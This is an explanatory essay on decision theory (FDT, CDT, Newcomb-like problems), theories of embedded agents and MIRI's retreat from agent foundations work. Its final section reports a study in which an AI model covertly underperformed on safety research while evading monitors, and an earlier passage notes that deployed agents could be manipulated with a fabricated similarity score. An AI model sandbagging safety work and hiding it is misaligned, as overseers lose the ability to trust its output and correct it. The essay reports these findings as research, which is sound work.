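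An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left holds a bomb that will burn the agent to death if it takes Left. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put a bomb in Left only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. Her predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. She wrote in a note that she had predicted Right. The agent is alone in the universe and will never face another predictor.

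An FDT agent takes Left because, if its procedure returned "Left", there would almost certainly be no bomb and it would save $100. By that reasoning, Right is better only for an agent that values its life at more than $10²⁶. MacAskill objects that an agent who knows for certain what each act will bring should choose the best result, which here means paying $100 rather than burning to death.

Abram Demski replied in the comments that the agent resembles a gambler who loses a bet at a trillion trillion to one and then calls the bet irrational. Under the problem's own probabilities, agents that take Left do better. MacAskill answered that judging by old probabilities would have people order an avocado sandwich even after learning that they prefer hummus. Demski pointed out that this objection fails because the best policy in advance is for people to order whichever sandwich they turn out to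 prefer.

The bomb case is harder to explain away. Demski's argument gives an agent good reason, before the prediction, to want to be the kind that takes Left. Once the agent sees the bomb, the argument supports taking Left only if the earlier probabilities should still determine its choice, which MacAskill denies. Another commenter noted that the answer may depend on what the simulated agent saw. If the simulated agent saw no bomb, an agent that does see one knows the predictor has made one of her rare mistakes, so an updateless agent can safely plan to take Right if it sees a bomb.

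Schwarz similarly objects that someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and who will never be blackmailed again, should pay. An FDT agent refuses if the blackmailer is reliable enough at predicting who will refuse, because such a blackmailer seldom targets refusers. But when the demand is $1,000 and the threatened loss is $1,000,000, the agent pays if blackmailers would mistakenly target a refuser more than once in 1,000 times.

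In another of Schwarz's cases, having children would make the agent miserable, but its father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. An FDT agent has children, because it might never have been born if FDT recommended otherwise. It ends up with a much worse life than a CDT agent.

### "Why aren't you rich?"

One-boxers often ask CDT's defenders why they aren't rich if taking both boxes is so rational. The best reply is that the two-boxer never had a chance at the million. The two-boxer faced an empty box and took the $1,000 that was available, while the one-boxer faced a full box and left $1,000 behind. Because they had different options, comparing their winnings is a poor way to judge who chose better. Non-smokers in the lesion world also live longer on average, but refraining from smoking isn't the cause.

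On this reply, a disposition to take one box can still be valuable. A CDT agent would commit to taking one box if it could do so before the prediction. MacAskill suggests judging acts and dispositions separately, so that defecting may be the right act even though the right sort of person cooperates. Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares about others and therefore cooperates with its copy.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a theory is a poor guide to rationality if, by its own standards, its followers should stop using it in future problems. They also call Newcomb's problem "fair" because the predictor rewards a choice and not the reasoning behind it, but they admit that they cannot define fairness precisely. A game that punishes anyone who chooses as an FDT agent would also depends only on choices, yet it is plainly unfair. Schwarz would compare theories across many decision problems,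 regardless of how the agent came to face them, and by that test CDT agents usually do better. An engineer who expects a machine to face predictors can accept all this and still design the machine to take one box.

The reply about different options does not cover the problem that gives *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) its title. Death, a perfect predictor, will be wherever the agent goes tomorrow. The agent can stay in Damascus or spend $1,000 fleeing to Aleppo. A CDT agent treats Death's location as independent of its choice, so whichever city it expects to choose, it has a reason to choose the other. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this agent, for $1, a truly random coin that Death cannot predict and that gives an even chance of survival. The agent declines because it evaluates its other options as if they already offered at least an even chance, even though it believes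 they mean certain death. This looks like a real problem for CDT, because Death is not rewarding anyone's irrationality, though Schwarz is not aware of any case that CDT, properly spelled out, gets wrong.

### What would change if the procedure's output changed?

All of FDT's recommendations depend on the graph G, and nobody has a general method for constructing it. A procedure that in fact returns "one box" can no more return "two boxes" than 6288 + 1048 can equal 3159, so supposing that it does is a logical counterfactual. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operator that would update an agent's beliefs on any such supposition, but they could not define one, so they assume that the agent already has the right graph. They say that finding such graphs may be the largest open problem for their theory.

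Schwarz shows why this is hard. By the rules of a proof by contradiction, if FDT recommended two boxes, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars and a round square. An agent could refuse to draw those conclusions, but its beliefs would then violate the laws of probability, because it would be certain of the axioms of arithmetic while supposing something they refute. It is also unclear how much else should change, such as whether a procedure that returned a different answer in Newcomb's problem would also behave differently in the desert.

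MacAskill asks when two systems count as running the same procedure. His example is a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of an answer exactly when an ordinary calculator doesn't. The two machines compute the same function in different notation if the foreign sign means "positive", but different functions if it means "negative". MacAskill thinks that no physical fact determines which reading is correct, and so there is no fact about whether a predictor is running the agent's procedure.

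Many predictors would not run the agent's decision procedure in any sense. A predictor might only know that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. FDT would apparently treat that as a mere correlation and recommend taking two boxes, although the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works.

Demski agrees that logical counterfactuals are a "grave difficulty" that would seem damning if another theory could avoid it, but argues that none can. An EDT agent that can prove what it will do cannot condition on doing anything else. Demski first argued that CDT has the same problem because physics is mathematics, but withdrew this after a reader pointed out that one can change the state of a physical system in a model and calculate what follows. Logical induction is only a partial answer, because the way it conditions on uncertain logical facts behaves more like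 EDT. Demski also cites toy models in which provability defines which acts an agent can take.

These replies extend the problem to other theories without solving it, and it remains more serious for FDT. A CDT agent needs a graph of causes, which experiments can often reveal, but there is no comparable way to test what depends on the output of a function. The right graph seems obvious for two identical programs given identical inputs. At the other extreme is a predictor who knows only the agent's nationality, and FDT has no principled way to decide where between these cases the dependence ends.

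### Two proposals from 2026

The statistician Radford Neal thinks the debate has suffered because the predictors are described too vaguely. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), he describes predictors that use real statistical patterns and are just accurate enough for EDT and CDT to disagree. He argues that people facing them should take both boxes. Near-perfect prediction of a human being would require simulating the person's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, people cannot tell whether they are the simulation, whose choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, so even a CDT agent should take one box.

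These verdicts are close to those of FDT on MacAskill's reading, and reaching them doesn't require logical counterfactuals. But Neal's argument about simulation concerns humans. FairBot predicts its opponent by proof, without running it, so software can be predicted very accurately without simulating an agent that might be oneself.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, responds to Schwarz's complaint that nobody has defined what it means for one theory to outperform another. Sjölander judges a theory by what would happen if someone enforced it across a population, for instance through education. Under certain assumptions, Sjölander's "personal decision theory" is optimal by this measure. It uses an agent's estimate of what an act would do for that agent, whereas CDT, as Sjölander defines it, uses the agent's estimate of the act's average effect across the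 population. The measure is explicit, but anyone who thinks theories should be compared on the same decision problems, however those problems arose, has no reason to accept it.

### What language models do

Language models already interact with copies of themselves. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues built a set of Newcomb-like questions, 130 of which test whether a model's attitudes favour EDT or CDT. They found that more capable models leaned towards EDT. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues report in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) that Anthropic saw the same trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7.

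To test choices as well as attitudes, Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and told each one how similar the other player was, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. They sampled each decision ten times. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0 per cent similarity and always cooperated at 100 per cent, reaching full cooperation between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 per cent of samples at 80 per cent similarity, but in none at 100 per cent.

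The models seem to have cooperated out of self-interest. Their written reasoning nearly always mentioned the model's own payoff and seldom the players' joint welfare. The argument that a similar player will make the same choice became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96 per cent of cases. GPT 5.4 mini tended to reason like a CDT agent, treating the other player as beyond its control.

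But most of the models did not check whether the score meant anything. Kundu and colleagues told five of them that the score came from one of ten tests, including two random ones, die rolls and coin tosses. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognised the random scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 per cent. Unlike FairBot, which requires a proof before it cooperates, most of these models needed only a number in a prompt. Kundu and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate deployed agents by making up a score.

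## How far has the theory of embedded agents come, and do researchers think it helps AI safety?

If two programs each try to predict the other by running it, neither finishes, so neither makes a choice. FairBot avoids this by searching for a proof of what the other program will do. But a proof can only establish what is certain, so this approach doesn't work for games with uncertain outcomes.

The standard example is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the coins match, and the second wins it if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has read the other's code. If the first is going to show heads, the second predicts this and shows tails, but the first should have predicted that and shown tails too. No pair of definite choices is consistent with both players predicting each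 other correctly and playing to win.

Game theorists let the players randomise and look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The only equilibrium in this game has each player showing heads half the time. But this method requires a list of the players, separate from the rest of the world, and an embedded agent isn't given one.

### Ending the regress

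Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, replace simulation with a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle. A program gives the oracle the code of some program M, which outputs 0 or 1, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, and may answer at random if it is exactly p. M may consult the same oracle, even about M itself.

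The random answers remove the paradoxes. For example, a program could ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 more than half the time, then do the opposite of what the answer predicts. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, so yes would be wrong. Always answering no fails in the same way. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is the one case where the oracle is allowed to answer at random. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can be consistent about all such programs.

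In matching pennies, the first player wins if the coins match and the second wins if they differ. Each player in effect asks the oracle whether heads is its better choice. If the second player showed heads more than half the time, the first would always show heads, so the second would always show tails, which is a contradiction. If the second showed heads less than half the time, the first would always show tails and the second would always show heads, which is also a contradiction. So the second player shows heads exactly half the time, and it has reason to mix its choices only if the first also shows heads half the time. All the randomness comes from the oracle.

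The general theorem is that agents who choose this way play a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle's answers to their questions are consistent. Many games have several equilibria, and each has an oracle that produces it, so the agents' reasoning does not determine which one they will play. The agents also follow CDT, so two copies of the same agent would still defect in a prisoner's dilemma.

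### AIXI variants that model themselves

AIXI considers only computable hypotheses and is not computable itself, so it is not among its own hypotheses. In 2015 MIRI researchers widened the hypotheses to include programs that consult a reflective oracle. The resulting agent, reflective AIXI, is itself such a program, so it can consider worlds that contain other agents like it. Wyeth and Hutter call the approach excellent and "perhaps underappreciated", mainly because a computer can approximate a suitable oracle through a series of guesses that eventually settle. Nobody has proved that an exactly optimal AIXI can be approximated this way. Wyeth and Hutter caution that reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat a chance to improve its own reasoning.

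They also examine the simpler repair that researchers had assumed would fail, in which AIXI predicts its actions and observations together as one sequence. Their test environment simply repeats each of the agent's actions back to it. They prove that, for some sequences of actions, the predictor never becomes lastingly confident that the next observation will match the last action. This happens because actions now count as evidence, so a hypothesis that predicts the echo perfectly still loses weight if it predicts the agent's actions badly. Ordinary AIXI learns the echo because it doesn't weigh hypotheses by how well they predict its actions.

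The damage may be limited. The predictor's probabilities can add up to less than 1 because some programs stop producing output. Rescaling them to add up to 1 lets the predictor learn any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the agent takes, though environments that involve chance remain an open problem. The failure also requires an adversary to pick the actions. Researchers were right that the predictor can fail, but nobody knows whether the agent would ever pick such a sequence of actions itself.

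### Learning to predict other learners

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) applies reflective oracles to a problem that the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised in 1993. A Bayesian player is sure to learn to predict an opponent if its starting beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give the opponent's real strategy some probability. But the opponent is learning too. Adding the opponent's best strategy to those the player considers possible changes the player's beliefs, and so the player's own best strategy, which may then be missing from those the opponent considers possible. Before reflective oracles, game theorists had found only small classes of strategies that avoid this circularity.

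The class of all strategies that a program with a reflective oracle can compute contains every computable strategy, along with best responses to any reasonable beliefs about the class. When Bayesian players know the rules of a repeated game, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium. For example, in matching pennies, players who care mostly about the current round end up showing heads about half the time.

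Players who do not know the game have to explore more than a strict Bayesian would. Wyeth and colleagues have them use Thompson sampling. Each player draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts on it for a while, and then draws again. The probability that each player's strategy is nearly a best response then approaches 1, even if the players do not know at first that other players exist.

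Earlier theorists had published proofs that such learning is impossible. One proof adds a tiny random amount to each payoff, so that heads and tails almost never have exactly equal value and a rational player has no reason to randomise. Wyeth and colleagues do not allow arbitrary changes of this kind, and their oracle influences the players' beliefs enough to make the two values exactly equal. Their result therefore depends heavily on the oracle, which all the players have to share. A computer can approximate the oracle, but it cannot determine how close the approximation is.

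### Cooperation through self-prediction

These players treat an opponent's current move as independent of their own. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by a team mostly at Google, drops that assumption. Each hypothesis its agents consider describes a whole universe that includes the agent, so the agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. The agent's action then becomes evidence about what similar agents are doing, as in EDT.

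The Google team works through a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents that care only about the current round. Neither knows that the other is a copy. Each starts with a probability α that it is, and otherwise treats the other's strategy as an independent random draw. Because they are in fact identical, they always make the same move, and every matching round makes the copy hypothesis more likely. In this example they begin to cooperate when

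α / (1 − α) > m,

where m is the probability that a randomly drawn strategy would have defected in every round so far. Suppose α is 10 per cent and m halves with each of the first few rounds. The left side is about 0.11, and m falls to 0.125 after three rounds and 0.0625 after four. The agents defect four times and cooperate from the fifth round on. If α is too small, they defect forever.

The result therefore depends on the starting beliefs. The Google team argues that a preference for simple hypotheses favours cooperation, because describing a universe with two identical agents takes about half as many bits as describing one with two different agents. This is a principled reason for a large α, but it persuades only people who already accept weighting hypotheses by simplicity.

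An agent that is certain to cooperate also needs a belief about what would happen if it defected, but that conditional probability is again undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. The team therefore gives defection a small probability and lets it shrink to zero. Cooperation looks best if that probability is assigned to both players defecting together, but defection looks best if it is assigned to the agent defecting alone. An agent that always cooperates never finds out which belief was right. The problem of logical counterfactuals therefore remains, as a problem of which prior to choose.

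The team argues that its theory, unlike AIXI, has a connection to current systems. Like the agents in the theory, AI agents built on language models use one model to predict both actions and observations, which makes the theory a plausible starting point for studying them.

### Infra-Bayesian agents in practice

Most guarantees for these agents require the truth to be among their hypotheses. Vanessa Kosoy and collaborators introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 in an attempt to remove this requirement. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps a set of probability distributions when it has no basis for weighting them, and it chooses the policy with the best worst case within that set. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent still counts the value it had assigned to them, so that its later choices agree with its original plan.

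Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a first small agent of this type in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. In their main experiment, the agent repeatedly chooses between two arms, one of which gives a reward 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. In a "risky" world, choosing the better arm can also lose the agent 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in a risky world, whereas the Bayesian agents do, and some of their probabilities are badly wrong.

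| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent beats a Bayesian whose prior is wildly wrong and ties with one whose prior is right. In mostly safe worlds, its caution leads to about a hundred times as much regret. These results fairly illustrate the benefits and drawbacks of worst-case reasoning, but the experiment does not test the case that motivates the theory, because the agent's hypotheses included both the safe and the risky worlds.

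Aryal and colleagues also gave the agent a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the opaque one. The agent took only the opaque box whenever the predictor was more than 55 per cent accurate, which is the best policy. It knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn. The code handles only problems with a few outcomes and no changing state, and the researchers leave scaling it up to future work.

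### Dewey's doubts and MIRI's replies

Daniel Dewey, who co-wrote the 2015 priorities, became a careful critic of the programme. By 2017 he led technical AI safety work at the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that had given MIRI a grant. He agreed with MIRI that AIXI and CDT are unsatisfying accounts of how an AI system should reason, and that some plausible design mistakes could be catastrophic. But he doubted that "highly reliable agent design", MIRI's name for this work at the time, would help prevent such mistakes.

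Dewey worried mainly that early advanced systems would not be understandable in MIRI's terms. He had found no case of anyone using a complete set of axioms for reasoning to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. If advanced AI came soon, it would probably resemble existing machine learning, which made the theory even less likely to apply.

He also gave weight to other researchers' reactions. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review five of MIRI's papers, and the reviews led it to think the research had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical work. He also thought training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of was more promising.

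Dewey put the chance that a mature version of MIRI's theory would significantly help AI safety at about 20 per cent if researchers did little other alignment work, and about 10 per cent given the other approaches. He still favoured funding some of it, since few others would and he thought a 10 per cent chance was worth something. He acknowledged that a lack of champions was not conclusive evidence against the work, because he believed MIRI's decision theory was good philosophy even though few philosophers championed it.

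Nate Soares replied for MIRI that it studied logical uncertainty because any system that reasons realistically about the physical world will face it, and designers who do not understand it will have to rely on guesswork. He said the work was never a list of fixes for particular failures. He compared early design mistakes to the choice, in the early 1970s, of how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security flaws. He suggested that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field already had, and he considered Shannon, Turing and Bayes better precedents for MIRI's work.

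Those precedents show that basic theory can matter enormously, but not that this theory will. Dewey asked for an example of a failure that it would address, and events since then have mostly favoured him. The leading systems are trained neural networks, which developers shape largely with human examples and feedback. None of the newer results on embedded agents provides the example he asked for. The infra-Bayesian agent comes closest to a working system, but its builders wrote it from scratch for toy problems.

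A defender of agent foundations can answer that both of Dewey's tests suit other fields better. In mathematics, a true theorem about an interesting object is enough. In an experimental science, researchers come to trust a theory when it predicts what happens. Researchers in agent foundations use theorems to find out whether a concept such as trust or choice has a coherent definition, and they are supposed to do this before anyone builds the systems that need the definition. A lack of applications is therefore weaker evidence against their work than it would be against a method for training neural networks. But the same defence could be made of a programme that was making no progress, so it is weak unless someone else eventually finds the definitions useful.

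### MIRI changes course

From 2017, MIRI put most of its effort into new alignment projects that involved more engineering, while continuing some of the theory. In December 2020, Soares wrote that the newer work had "largely failed". After several years of looking for alternatives, MIRI announced in January 2024 that it would prioritize policy and communications.

According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the reason was that the institute had become "increasingly pessimistic" that anyone would solve alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. In May, MIRI (2024) confirmed that it now ranked policy, communications and technical governance research above technical alignment research. At least one staff member disagreed, arguing that research was MIRI's real strength in the longer run.

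In mid-2024 MIRI parted with its agent foundations team. Its leaders had considered giving the team a new focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own funds, but decided against both. A staff member explained that the leaders did not have enough hope in the work to keep supporting it, though the staff member still thought it good that the work existed. One commenter asked why MIRI would give up this research if the point of a halt to AI development is to gain time for it. MIRI replied that it still sponsored some alignment work and might sponsor more.

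MIRI's change of course is some evidence against the theory, because the institute had once made these problems its main programme and no longer thought them worth its own money. But MIRI had lost confidence in technical alignment work of every kind, mostly because it thought time was short, and this makes the evidence weaker.

The researchers who left have not found a comparable organisation to work in. Supporters set up a small body called AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network, which applied for grants on behalf of several of these researchers. It received relatively little money, and individuals have mostly had to seek funding separately. Other work continues in scattered places. The charitable Long-Term Future Fund partly paid for Wyeth and Hutter's study. Google employs most of the team behind the self-predicting agents. Aryal and his co-authors, fourteen contributors and a mentor,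 worked through SPAR, a research mentoring programme, with money from the non-profit Kairos. They presented their results at a workshop in 2026.

### Could AI systems do the research?

MIRI chose these problems partly because it thought nobody could safely hand them over to an AI. That reason is no longer convincing for the part of the work that involves proving theorems. AI systems now prove major theorems, as Williams reported of Claude and the Riemann hypothesis, and a proof checker such as Lean lets people confirm a proof without trusting the system that found it. One might now give such a system a precise question, such as whether AIXI's own actions could ever stop it learning a simple environment.

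However, a proof checker confirms only that a theorem follows from its definitions. Wyeth and colleagues report that the 2016 version of their work had neither fully proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem nor stated it quite correctly. Lean would have caught a gap in the proof, but not a precise, provable statement of the wrong problem. Much of agent foundations consists of choosing definitions, and a system that chose them badly could return a true theorem that doesn't answer any question researchers have.

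A model may also fail to disclose this kind of carelessness. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when OpenAI framed the work as safety research and about 16 per cent when OpenAI framed it as research on making AI more capable. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

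OpenAI's result does not directly apply to theorems about oracles. The company did not find the exact cause, but the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about tasks such as teaching models to evade monitors, and a mathematician's question is unlikely to raise such doubts. However, OpenAI could measure the drop because it had graded items. Nobody has an answer key for whether a definition of trust between agents is the right one, so a similar decline in work on such definitions would be much harder to notice.

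MIRI's claim therefore holds better for choosing the questions than for proving the answers. One supporter of the departing team reasoned similarly and concluded that people will need to have this kind of work ready if there is a period when AI can speed up alignment research. That argument supports keeping a few specialists employed, and accepting it requires much less confidence in the theory than MIRI had in 2015.
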